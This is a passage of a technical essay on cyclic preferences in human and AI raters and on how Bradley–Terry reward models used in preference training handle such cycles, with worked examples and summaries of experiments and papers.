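| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) | no | 29 | 11 | 8 |

The paper's summary figure is 35% of 116 participants, but no data are available for 26 of them because Tversky and Montgomery dropped them after a pretest. In the three studies that tested everyone, 31 of 77 people (40%) had a majority cycle, and 19 of the 77 (25%) also violated a triangle inequality. The 25% is better evidence of cyclic preferences, since a mixture of rankings could explain the other 12 people's choices. That share varied by study, from none of 18 people to 11 of 30.

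These shares may be somewhat too high. The Bayes factors establish that a formula such as a₀ + a₁d describes someone's choices well, but that formula can also describe a person with a consistent ranking. Ranyard and colleagues then classified the person as cyclic or not from the best estimates of its two numbers, ignoring the uncertainty in them. Someone whose choices between A and E were close to even could be classified either way.

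On the other hand, cycles in one set of choices predicted cycles in another, which random error would not do. Tversky and Montgomery had used pretests to identify people who seemed likely to cycle. Ranyard and colleagues made similar predictions for two of the replications, using the same people's choices under time pressure or among different lotteries. A cyclic model had strong support for 20 of the 29 people predicted to cycle, but for only 5 of the 31 others.

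A share of 25% is hard to reconcile with the 1% that Birnbaum reports, though differences between the studies could matter. Birnbaum and Gutierrez looked for a cycle among three particular lotteries and offered much larger prizes. Ranyard and colleagues counted a cycle among any of the ten possible triples, and their analysis of win rates can't distinguish slow changes of mind from other variation. The true share on Tversky's lotteries is therefore uncertain, but both approaches indicate that most people do not have cyclic preferences among them.

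### A newer set of gambles

David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna published a different design in 2018, using gambles with three equally likely prizes. In one set of three, X pays £15, £15 or £3; Y always pays £10; and Z pays £27, £5 or £5. If the gambles are played independently, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Anyone who always picks whichever gamble is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle.

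One hundred people judged 11 such triples twice. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) reports that a reanalysis with the true-and-error model attributed 11% of the preference patterns to the predicted cycle and about 18% to the reverse cycle. The reverse cycle would be expected from people who give extra weight to large differences in prize, as in theories of regret. Cycles were statistically significant in four of the 11 triples.

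Those figures could mean that a few people always cycle or that many people cycle occasionally. To find out which, Birnbaum had 22 people make each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Most were consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen showed signs that their true preferences had changed during the study. This is the strongest evidence that some individuals have cyclic preferences, because the method accounts for both mistakes and changes of mind, and because Birnbaum had earlier been sceptical. But the group was small, and Butler and Pogrebna had designed the gambles to produce cycles.

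### From lotteries to long texts

People did not compare texts in any of these experiments. The closest case is a second experiment in Tversky's 1969 paper, in which people chose between hypothetical job applicants who differed in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Each person judged each pair only three times, too few for the methods Regenwetter and colleagues used.

Whether the results carry over depends partly on how raters compare responses. In one class of models, a person forms an overall judgement of each option and then compares the judgements, which always gives a transitive order, apart from errors. In the other class, which includes the additive difference model, the person compares the options one quality at a time and then combines the differences, which can produce cycles. Lotteries encourage the second approach because each has only two features, both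 easy to see. When Montgomery asked participants to think aloud, they tended to compare the chances of winning separately from the prizes.

Raters who read one long answer and then another may form an overall impression of each, while raters who work through a list of criteria (accuracy first, then tone, then length) are closer to the process Tversky described. Cycles may therefore be more likely when developers ask for judgements criterion by criterion, though none of these studies tested this.

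The evidence is against the lexicographic semiorder, in which people ignore small differences, as the usual cause of the lottery cycles. Among the people with cycles in the data that Ranyard and colleagues analysed, the additive difference formula fit better than the semiorder for 31, the semiorder fit better for four, and six were undecided. This matters because if people had cycles from ignoring small differences to save effort, more careful raters might not have them.

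Birnbaum reports a more direct test of the lexicographic semiorder, under which people would ignore a chance shared by both gambles and choose by the prizes alone. When people could have either a 5% chance of $4.25 and otherwise $3.25, or a 5% chance of $7.25 and otherwise $1.25, an estimated 95% preferred the first. When the chance of the higher prize rose to 95% in both gambles, only 7% did. Birnbaum suspects that any real cycles on Tversky's lotteries arise because two slightly different pie charts look identical. If he is right, the cycles are little evidence of how people compare texts. If people do weigh one advantage against another as the additive difference model describes, careful raters could have cycles too.

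Tversky also spaced his lotteries so that small differences between neighbours add up to a large difference between A and E. Three responses to an ordinary prompt will seldom be spaced this way, so cycles among them are probably rarer than among his lotteries. But texts differ in many more qualities than lotteries do, which leaves more room for trade-offs. Ranyard and colleagues do not claim that their formula applies beyond this lottery task.

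Measuring cycles in judgements of text would require the same rater to compare the same three responses many times. Researchers put unrelated comparisons between repetitions so that people don't repeat their earlier choices from memory. That may work for lotteries, which look much alike, but a rater who has read three long responses will probably recognise them the next day and may repeat the earlier verdict.

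## Cycles in groups of raters and in AI judges

Developers usually fit a reward model to answers pooled from many raters, so the group's preferences matter more for training than any individual's. A group can have cyclic preferences even if all its members are consistent, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. Among the ten raters from the first section, for example, six prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and seven prefer C to A.

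The paradox arises because the majorities consist of different people. A rater who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C, but only the three raters with the ranking A, B, C do both. The other three who prefer A to B put C first, and the other three who prefer B to C put A last, so all six prefer C to A.

If the raters are consistent, at most one of the three majorities in a cycle can reach 75%. When 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, at least half must hold both preferences. By the triangle inequality, at least that many prefer A to C, so C cannot beat A.

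### What makes a group cycle

Raters can disagree without their majority preferences forming a cycle. Suppose three answers differ only in length (short, medium and long), and each rater prefers answers closer to their own ideal length. Some raters put the short answer first and others the long one, but nobody puts the medium one last. Anyone who prefers short to medium must therefore rank them short, medium, long. If most raters do, the same majority prefers short to long, so long can't beat short and complete the cycle. The same argument with short and long swapped rules out a cycle in the other direction. For the same reason, elections can't produce cycles if all voters judge the candidates by their distance on a single left–right spectrum. In the ten-rater example, each answer comes last for at least three raters, so no single scale like this can explain their rankings.

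A group's preferences can form a cycle when answers differ in several qualities and raters weigh those qualities differently. Suppose three answers rank, from best to worst, A, B, C in accuracy; B, C, A in clarity; and C, A, B in friendliness. If a third of the raters care only about accuracy, a third only about clarity, and a third only about friendliness, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, which is the same cycle as Jim's advisor has.

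*Beyond Arrow* (2026) shows how easily conflicting qualities produce a cycle somewhere. It treats six metrics, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, as voters that rank language models on a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. In 51 of the subjects, at least one set of three metrics produced a majority cycle among at least one set of three models. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six metrics, and many sets of models to test with each, so the result doesn't mean that a typical set of three models cycles. Metrics such as accuracy and running time also conflict more sharply than most raters do.

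The number of responses matters for a similar reason. Three responses form only one triple, while ten form 120, and any of these triples could contain a cycle.

### Random rankings and real elections

The textbook calculation assumes that every ranking is equally likely and that voters rank independently, which social choice theorists call impartial culture. Three voters can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. The figure rises with the number of voters and levels off at about 8.8%. With 25 voters, the chance that no option beats all the others is 8.4% for three options, 24% for five and 48% for ten. With more than three options, the chance of any cycle is higher still, because even when one option beats all the others, the rest can form a cycle.

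Real elections have fewer cycles. A summary of 37 studies found cycles in 25 of 265 elections, or 9.4%, but researchers are more likely to report elections that have cycles. Less selective samples give lower figures. Among 883 three-candidate contests that researchers extracted from the ranked ballots of 84 elections, 0.7% had a cycle. A database of 189 ranked elections in the United States between 2004 and 2022 contains one cycle, in a 2021 Minneapolis city council race with narrow margins.

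Cycles become less common as the number of voters grows, although impartial culture predicts the opposite. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service for non-political polls, found cycles in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. This suggests that most cycles in small groups are accidents of who happened to vote. If voters share enough preferences to produce clear majorities, these accidental cycles disappear as more people vote. Panels of raters are often small, so we should expect more cycles in their votes than in a large election, but many of those cycles would disappear in a larger panel.

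### Are cycles nearly certain among many responses?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They prove that if at least three raters have independent random rankings of n responses, then

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability of having no cycle thus shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward models are fundamentally unable to capture human preferences in full.

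A short calculation for three raters shows why the probability approaches 1:

1. Divide the responses into separate groups of three. In a random ranking, the order within one group is independent of the order within another.
2. Each group has a cycle with probability 12/216 = 1/18.
3. With n/3 groups, the probability that none has a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3).

The probability of at least one cycle is therefore at least 44% for 30 responses and at least 99.7% for 300. The true probabilities are higher because this calculation ignores triples that span different groups.

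The result depends on how the raters' rankings arise. In the first version of the paper, Liu and colleagues defended impartial culture by arguing that answers to subjective questions can vary so widely with age, gender and culture that they approach a uniform spread over all rankings. In the revised version, which the *Annals of Statistics* has accepted, they call the same assumption "strong and often unrealistic" and extend the result to the Luce model, which can give good responses an advantage over bad ones. In this model each response has a positive weight, and raters build their rankings from the top down, choosing the next response with probability proportional to its weight.

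Agreement between raters gives a rough test of impartial culture, the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. Under that assumption, two raters would agree on half of all pairs on average. The contractors who judged responses for InstructGPT agreed on about 73%. Two random raters would agree that often if, in each pair, 84% of the population preferred the same response. Impartial culture therefore describes those raters poorly on average, although some prompts may have divided them evenly.

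The Luce model can accommodate agreement of this kind, but there is a deeper problem with concluding that no reward model can fit. The theorem is about majorities within a fixed panel of raters. The preference function is about a rater drawn at random from the whole population, and under both models it has no cycles:

- Under impartial culture, P(A ≻ B) is exactly 0.5 for every pair, so a reward model that gives all responses the same reward is correct.
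- If raters build their rankings as the Luce model describes, P(A ≻ B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)), where w is the weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r = log w, so a scalar reward fits the population perfectly.

The cycles in the theorem arise from which raters happened to join the panel. As the number of responses grows, more of them have nearly equal appeal, and a small panel's majority vote between two such responses is close to a coin flip. A developer who cares only about a particular team of 40 contractors could still regard the team's cycles as real. But in the accuracy, clarity and friendliness example, the cycle comes from lasting differences in values, so a larger panel would show it too. We can't infer from the theorem how common cycles of that kind are.

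### Why human preference data cannot show cycles

In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that real preferences often have cyclic patterns, but they cite Tversky's lotteries, work on voting and an earlier machine-learning paper. They test their own method for representing cycles partly on synthetic preferences. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) describe preferences from large, varied populations as "often intransitive". The preferences in their larger experiments come from three judges, each transitive, so any cycles arise from pooling them. These experiments test how a method handles cycles, but they don't measure how often human raters produce them.

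A brief search found no direct count of cycles in human preference data for language models. One may exist, but most datasets can't be used to count cycles because they have only two responses per prompt and one label per pair. Detecting a cycle in a group's preferences requires at least three responses to the same prompt, with labels from many raters for each pair.

Adding a third response would not help much if each pair still had one label from a different rater. If the population fits Bradley–Terry, with P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C) both equal to 0.6 and P(A ≻ C) equal to 0.69, the three labels would form a cycle 22% of the time, even though the population's majority preferences do not cycle. For the ten raters, whose majorities do cycle, the rate is 30%. We can learn almost nothing from a single triple about which kind of population produced it, and a difference in the overall rate could equally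 come from a change in how close the contests are.

Collecting more labels per pair would separate the two cases, but it would be expensive. If 60% of the population prefers A to B, a sample of about 68 raters has an even chance of showing a majority for A that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A cycle has three such majorities, so a single prompt would need more than 200 labels. Asking each rater to rank all the responses would cost less, because each ranking covers every pair, and the group's majority preferences could still form a cycle. But enough raters would have to rank the same responses, and developers who want their reward model to cover many prompts have little reason to pay for that.

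### How often AI judges give cyclic verdicts

Cycles are much easier to count when the rater is a language model, because it can compare every pair cheaply. AI judges now supply many of the labels in preference training. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes pairwise comparison by AI judges as a core part of the training of models such as Kimi K2 and Nemotron 3.

The natural benchmark is a judge that flips a coin for each pair. Like an indifferent rater who picks at random, it produces cycles in 25% of triples. This is higher than the 8.8% for voters with random rankings because each voter's choices are consistent, whereas the coin flips are independent. With four responses, there are six pairs and 64 possible patterns. Only 24 of these correspond to a ranking, so 62.5% contain a cycle.

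For large sets of responses, 25% is also close to the maximum. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a measure that the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith devised for human judges, the coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − (number of cyclic triples) / (largest possible number of cyclic triples).

A judge with no cycles scores ζ = 1. As the number of responses grows, the largest possible number of cyclic triples approaches a quarter of all triples, so ζ approaches 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triples that cycle. A judge who picks at random produces cycles in about a quarter of triples and therefore scores close to 0.

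*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models from 2023 as judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges compared answers from sets of three language models, one pair at a time, on instructions from AlpacaEval, a public benchmark of open-ended requests. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the resulting probabilities. GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21 to 23% of instructions regardless of the gaps in quality, which is close to the rate coin-flipping would produce.

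*Voting with the Graph* covers newer judges and uses a different measure, the share of prompts with at least one cycle. Each judge compared all pairs among four responses to a prompt. The reported share ranged from about 5% to 9% across leading models.

| Judge | Responses compared | Share with a cycle or other violation | Share with a cycle under coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | 4.0–8.5% | 25% |
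| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | 20.9–22.9% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 8.2% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 2.3–6.7%, depending on the prompt | 62.5% |

The percentages for three and four responses are not directly comparable. Without ties, if a set of four responses contains a cycle, one or two of its four triples are cyclic. GPT-5.2's 5.0% therefore means that 1.3% to 2.5% of triples are cyclic, and DeepSeek-V3.2's 8.2% means that 2.1% to 4.1% are. The newer judges look more consistent than GPT-4-Turbo by this measure, but they judged different responses.

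Ties complicate the comparison further. About 8% of the verdicts in *Voting with the Graph* were ties, which can't be part of a cycle under its definition. The instructions for Qwen3-32B that produced the fewest cycles (2.3%) also produced the lowest accuracy (76.8%), while those that produced the most cycles (6.7%) had the highest accuracy (85.7%). Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain that cautious instructions lead to more ties, which leaves fewer verdicts that could conflict. A judge may therefore have a low cycle rate only because it often declares ties.

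### Noise or stable preference

Random mistakes could account for all of these rates. If a judge has a fixed ranking and gets each verdict wrong independently with probability e, a triple forms a cycle with probability e(1 − e). An error rate of 4% to 9% would produce as many cycles as Xu and colleagues found for GPT-4-Turbo, and a rate of about a third would match GPT-3.5-Turbo. Judges make more mistakes when responses are close in quality, which would also explain why similar models produced more cycles. But stable cycles should also be more common among similar responses, because trade-offs between qualities matter most when no response is clearly better, so this pattern is consistent with both explanations.

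Liu, Zhang and colleagues assume that cycles are mostly random error, so before training they remove the verdicts that appear to cause them. On a benchmark of difficult requests, the resulting model scored 52.9%, compared with 51.6% when they left the cycles in and 51.0% when they reversed the suspect verdicts. They take the low score from reversing as evidence that the judge was uncertain rather than confidently wrong. But scores varied by about one point between training runs, so these differences are weak evidence. Removing contradictory verdicts might also help if the contradictions were stable rather than random.

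At least some of the errors are systematic. Language models often favour a response because of its position in the prompt. A judge that always picked the first response would choose A over B, B over C and C over A if each pair were shown in that order. Xu and colleagues found that swapping the order of the responses changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was far less sensitive to position, and evaluating both orders reduced its violations of transitivity by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order. Some violations remained even when all three verdicts were the same in both orders. They suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs, as in the additive difference model of human choice.

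Those remaining cases are the best candidates for stable cyclic preferences in an AI judge, but they don't form a general pattern. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycle among the 20 models they compared (1,140 triples). Any cycles the judge has on particular instructions therefore don't all run in the same direction.

Repeating the comparisons would be a more direct test. Pokharel and colleagues point out that consistency within one run does not imply agreement between runs, or the reverse. A judge that picked a new random ranking for each run would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would keep changing, while a judge with a fixed cycle would repeat it every time. They asked three models to prioritise homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama had the fewest cycles within a run, but Qwen's rankings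 agreed best from one run to the next. If random error were the only cause of both the cycles and the disagreement between runs, we might expect the same model to do best on both measures.

Still, their measure of agreement compares whole rankings, which can stay the same while individual verdicts change. To show that a judge has a stable cycle, researchers would have to repeat the same three comparisons, balance the order of the responses, and check whether the cycle keeps returning in the same direction. The judge would also need some randomness in its answers. Xu and colleagues ran theirs at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly deterministic, so a cycle that began as an arbitrary error would look as stable as a real preference. Collecting more labels at this setting would not average out the cycle, and the reward model would have to fit it whatever its cause.

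## What a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from a cycle

When developers fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to cyclic preferences, the training loss settles and every response gets a score, so nothing visibly goes wrong. For the ten raters, C scores highest and A lowest, although six of the ten prefer A to B and six prefer B to C. This order follows from a condition that the fitted rewards always satisfy.

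### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Suppose that raters compare responses i and j n_ij times and choose i in a share P(i ≻ j) of those comparisons. Write r_i for the reward of response i. The total loss has one term for each pair:

loss = −Σ n_ij [P(i ≻ j) log σ(r_i − r_j) + P(j ≻ i) log σ(r_j − r_i)].

Training lowers this loss until no small change in any reward can reduce it further.

1. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z). The slope of one pair's term with respect to r_i is therefore −n_ij [P(i ≻ j)(1 − σ(r_i − r_j)) − P(j ≻ i) σ(r_i − r_j)].
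2. Since P(j ≻ i) = 1 − P(i ≻ j), this simplifies to −n_ij [P(i ≻ j) − σ(r_i − r_j)].
3. At the minimum, these slopes add up to zero for each response i, so

Σ_j n_ij σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j n_ij P(i ≻ j).

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for response i, and the right side is the number it actually had. The fitted model matches every response's total number of wins, even though its predictions for every pair can be wrong.

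*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that exactly one set of ratings, up to an added constant, satisfies this condition even when the results are intransitive. But if a response wins every comparison, its reward keeps growing unless developers penalise large rewards, because no finite reward predicts a 100% win rate.

### Why the reward follows the Borda score

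If raters compare all pairs equally often, the n_ij cancel. Define F(x) = Σ_j σ(x − r_j), where the sum runs over all responses, including i itself. That extra term adds σ(0) = ½, so the condition becomes

F(r_i) = ½ + Σ_{j≠i} P(i ≻ j).

F increases with x, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when the sum of its win rates is larger. Dividing this sum by the number of opponents gives the response's average win rate, called its Borda score. The reward model therefore ranks responses by Borda score, as the Borda count ranks candidates in an election.

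*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this result for preference training. The proof assumes that pairs are drawn uniformly at random, that data are unlimited, and that the reward model can give any response any score. The paper applies the result to "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the criterion the rater had in mind. The ten raters disagree because of hidden context, since the reward model's input includes the answers but not which group of raters each comparison came from.

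The researchers trained reward models on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The model trained only on helpfulness did so for 52.4% of prompts, the model trained only on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the model trained on both for 25.1%. They attribute the last figure to Borda aggregation. But almost any single score fitted to a mixture of two criteria would produce a figure between the other two, so the experiment is stronger evidence of the harm from hidden context than of the Borda rule. Their remedy estimates a range of scores for each response and uses the low end. The better of two versions reduced the figure to 13.4%, with slightly lower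 accuracy on helpfulness.

### Fitting the ten raters

The win rates of the three answers add up to 0.9 for A (0.6 + 0.3), 1.0 for B (0.4 + 0.6) and 1.1 for C (0.7 + 0.4). Set B's reward to 0. The sums are symmetric around B's, so A and C get rewards of −x and x. C's predicted wins must equal its actual wins:

σ(x) + σ(2x) = 1.1, which gives x ≈ 0.134.

| | Share of raters | Prediction of the fitted model |
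|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| B over C | 60% | 47% |
| C over A | 70% | 57% |

The model gets two of the three majorities backwards. It underestimates all three by the same 13 percentage points because it has to match each response's total wins. If it underestimates A's win rate against B, it has to overestimate A's win rate against C by the same amount, and the same applies to the other two responses. Only C's majority over A, which was slightly larger than the others, stays above 50% in the model's predictions.

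That difference comes from the tenth rater. Without this rater, each majority in the cycle would be exactly two thirds and all three rewards would be equal. The tenth rater ranks the answers C, B, A, so the rewards follow that order. A would have come first and C last if this rater had ranked them A, B, C. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with three groups of nearly equal size, where a tiny change in group sizes switches the reward-maximising policy from always giving one response to always giving another.

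Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that the Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Three of the ten raters rank the answers A, B, C, so they like C least. If two of them claimed to prefer B to A, B's sum would rise from 1.0 to 1.2 and B would overtake C.

Policy training then magnifies the small lead. If the reference policy gives the three answers equally often, the trained policy gives C 75% of the time when β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.1, and 99.9% of the time when β is 0.02. As the penalty gets weaker, training converges on C, an answer that six of the ten raters like less than B. (What the policy should do instead depends on what counts as best when every answer loses to another.)

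Developers could not detect any of this from the training loss. For one pair, we can rewrite the loss as

−P(i ≻ j)(r_i − r_j) − log σ(r_j − r_i).

When we add this up over all pairs, the loss depends on the win rates only through each response's total, so two populations with the same totals produce the same loss for every possible set of rewards. A second population whose true preferences were the 47%, 47% and 57% in the right-hand column of the table would be close to indifferent, have no cycle and fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, yet the lowest average loss is 0.689 for both populations. The reward model ranks 50% of individual choices correctly for the ten raters and 54% for the second population, but developers would be unlikely to notice such a gap in a dataset with thousands of prompts.

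### Dependence on which pairs raters compare

If some pairs are more common in the data than others, the rewards no longer follow the Borda score. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the training loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities. This average weights each pair by how often raters compare it, so the model fits the most common pairs best, and missing pairs have no influence.

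With three responses, leaving out one pair breaks the cycle. The model can then match the other two win rates exactly, and it predicts the missing one by multiplying the odds along the chain. Any of the three answers can come first:

| Missing pair | Order of the rewards | Prediction for the missing pair | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C | A over C, 69% | 30% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B over A, 78% | 40% |
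| B and C | C, A, B | C over B, 78% | 40% |

In each row the loss is as low as any model could achieve. A test set with the same missing pair would not reveal the error either.

Some ways of building a dataset rule out cycles. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources, such as a strong model and a weak one, the data always fit Bradley–Terry. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the strong source and its probability under the weak one. If developers always label the strong source's answer as the winner, they can't learn from the data whether raters' preferences cycle.

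In ordinary preference training, a policy generates the pairs, so it determines how often each pair appears. Munos and colleagues use the condition on predicted and observed wins to show that the fitted model correctly predicts every response's win rate against that policy. They then prove that unless Bradley–Terry fits the preferences perfectly, changing how often the policy gives each response can change the learned rewards.

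This matters because developers may collect comparisons in several rounds, each time using the latest policy. Fresh comparisons keep the reward model accurate for the responses the policy now gives, but with cyclic preferences they can also make successive policies cycle through the same responses. Suppose that after the first round the policy gives C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each, and developers fit a new reward model only to new comparisons. Nearly all the informative comparisons now involve C. B wins 60% of its comparisons with C and A wins only 30%, so B gets the highest reward (0.33 above C, with A 0.76 below C). If the next policy mostly gives B, A gets the highest reward in the following round, because only A beats B. After that, C ranks first again. Keeping the old comparisons would slow this cycling, but the ranking would still depend on the policy's history. *Open Problems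 in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the differences between preference training and an election, where the candidates are fixed.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study repeated rounds in which each new policy multiplies the old one's probabilities by an exponential of the reward. They prove that this process can stop only when all the responses the policy still gives have the same reward. The result of Munos and colleagues then implies that each of those responses wins exactly half the time against the policy. For the ten raters, this happens only if the policy always gives the same answer, which leaves nothing to compare, or if it gives all three answers in one particular mixture. Dong and colleagues regard such stopping points as degenerate because the reward no longer ranks the responses, though the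 mixture is arguably the best policy.

### The same error without a cycle

Fitted ratings can put the wrong response first even without a cycle, as they did with Bertrand and colleagues' three players. The Borda score, the sum of a response's win rates against the others, explains why. If the players are treated as three responses with P(A ≻ B) = P(A ≻ C) = 0.55 and P(B ≻ C) = 0.95, A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both of the others. But the win rates add up to 1.10 for A, 1.40 for B and 0.50 for C, so B gets the highest reward, 0.44 above A, and C gets the lowest, 0.89 below A.

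Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example. 60% of raters value response A at 10, and the rest value it at 0. 90% value B at 3, and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values C at 2. 60% of raters prefer A to each alternative, and in this example A also has the highest average value (6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C). Yet B gets the highest reward, because 90% of raters prefer B to C.

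Inattention could produce this pattern even if all raters would agree after careful thought. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models raters who notice some differences more easily than others. If B's advantage over C is obvious but A's advantage over either is hard to spot, the comparisons with A are close to even while B beats C by a wide margin. Xing constructs a case in which the majority favours the better response in every pair, but the fitted reward still ranks the best response second.

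Xing also examined human votes between pairs of chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers. The votes contained a "cyclic component" larger than sampling noise could explain. The term refers to violations of Bradley–Terry's additivity condition, which can occur without a majority cycle, as in the example with win rates of 55%, 55% and 95%. The result is therefore good evidence that Bradley–Terry does not fit these votes exactly, but it doesn't establish that any three chatbots form a majority cycle.

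### Faults of scalar rewards and faults of Bradley–Terry

*Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that no scalar reward model can perfectly capture cyclic preferences, so any such model must get at least one majority preference in the cycle wrong.

Fitting Bradley–Terry to the ten raters' choices gives the rewards C > B > A, which match only one of the three majorities. The rewards A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B would each match two. In the case without a cycle, the fit puts B above A, although any rewards with A > B > C would match every majority. Both errors come from the Bradley–Terry formula and its loss, which trade a small majority in one comparison against a large one in another.

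The learned reward depends on how often each pair is sampled, partly because the reward is a scalar and partly because of the training loss. If preferences cycle, no scalar reward can match the majority on every pair, and training on average loss tends to produce mismatches on the rarer pairs. If the majority preferences form a ranking, a different loss can recover it even when some pairs appear much more often than others, as long as every pair appears often enough to show which option the majority prefers.

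Restricting the reward model creates further problems. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) considers rewards that are linear in known features of the responses. With the standard loss, such a reward can contradict the majority ranking even when one exists and the linear model could represent it. It can also put a response below another that every rater likes less. Training on majority preferences instead of individual ones fixes the first problem but not the second. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Dong and colleagues report that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss fixes both. Neither remedy addresses cycles, because the requirement to respect majorities applies only when they form a ranking.

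### One label for each pair

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025), Xiao, Shi and colleagues argue that preference training works so well, despite following a voting rule with these defects, because real datasets seldom contain several opinions on the same pair. They assume that exactly one rater labels each pair of responses to a prompt, so every observed win rate is 0 or 1. A response's Borda score then depends only on how many comparisons it wins. If one response wins all its comparisons, it gets the highest reward, and if the labels form a ranking, the rewards follow it. If three labels form a cycle, the three responses get equal rewards.

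The proof is sound, but when each pair has only one label, the majority it refers to is a single rater's choice. In the case without a cycle, suppose that one rater, chosen independently at random, labels each pair. A wins both its comparisons about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55) and B wins both of its comparisons 43% of the time (0.45 × 0.95). In another 25% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all the rewards are equal. The reward model therefore puts B first more often than A, although most raters prefer A to B. For the ten raters, C comes first 28% of the time, B 24% and A 18%, with equal rewards in the remaining 30%.

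The assumption also rarely holds in practice. It requires a label for every pair of responses, whereas in a typical dataset each response appears in only one pair. Xiao and colleagues cite InstructGPT, but its contractors ranked the responses, so the rewards for a prompt would follow one contractor's ranking. If one of the ten raters ranked the responses to each prompt, C would come first for 40% of prompts, and A and B for 30% each.

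Generalisation also causes a problem. Suppose many prompts have answers resembling A, B and C. A neural network that can't memorise each label will fit the average over similar prompts. The averages are again the win rates of 60%, 60% and 70%, so the model returns to the Borda order.

For datasets with several raters per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the individual labels with a single majority label. The reward then ranks responses by how many others they beat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. This corrects the ranking in the case without a cycle, where A beats two responses, B beats one and C beats none. No finite rewards fit such labels exactly, so developers would again have to penalise large rewards. For the ten raters, each response beats one other, so all three rewards are equal and the policy stays at the reference policy. A tie seems more defensible than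 putting C first because of one rater, but the method ignores the size of the majorities. It also requires knowing which response the majority prefers. If 55% of raters prefer A to B, a random panel of three will favour B about 43% of the time.

### Responses that the reward model cannot tell apart

Dong and colleagues reply in a different way. Most impossibility results treat responses as a fixed list of options, but a reward model first turns each response into a list of numbers, its embedding, and then computes the reward from that. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same reward. They show that the excess loss, meaning the loss above the lowest that any model of preferences could achieve, splits into two parts:

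excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

Embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. Agreement cost is the misfit that remains because no scalar reward matches the preferences between the responses that the model can distinguish. If each larger embedding preserves all the distinctions of the smaller ones, adding detail reduces the embedding loss but can expose cycles that a coarser embedding had hidden.

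The ten raters illustrate both parts. The table shows the average excess loss over the three pairs with the best possible rewards:

| What the reward model can distinguish | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.041 | 0 | 0.041 |
| C from the other two | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| All three answers | 0 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

If the model can't distinguish A from B, it treats them as one option and has no cycle to fit. It correctly learns that C beats a random choice between A and B 55% of the time. But six of the raters still prefer B to C, and the policy still learns to give C.

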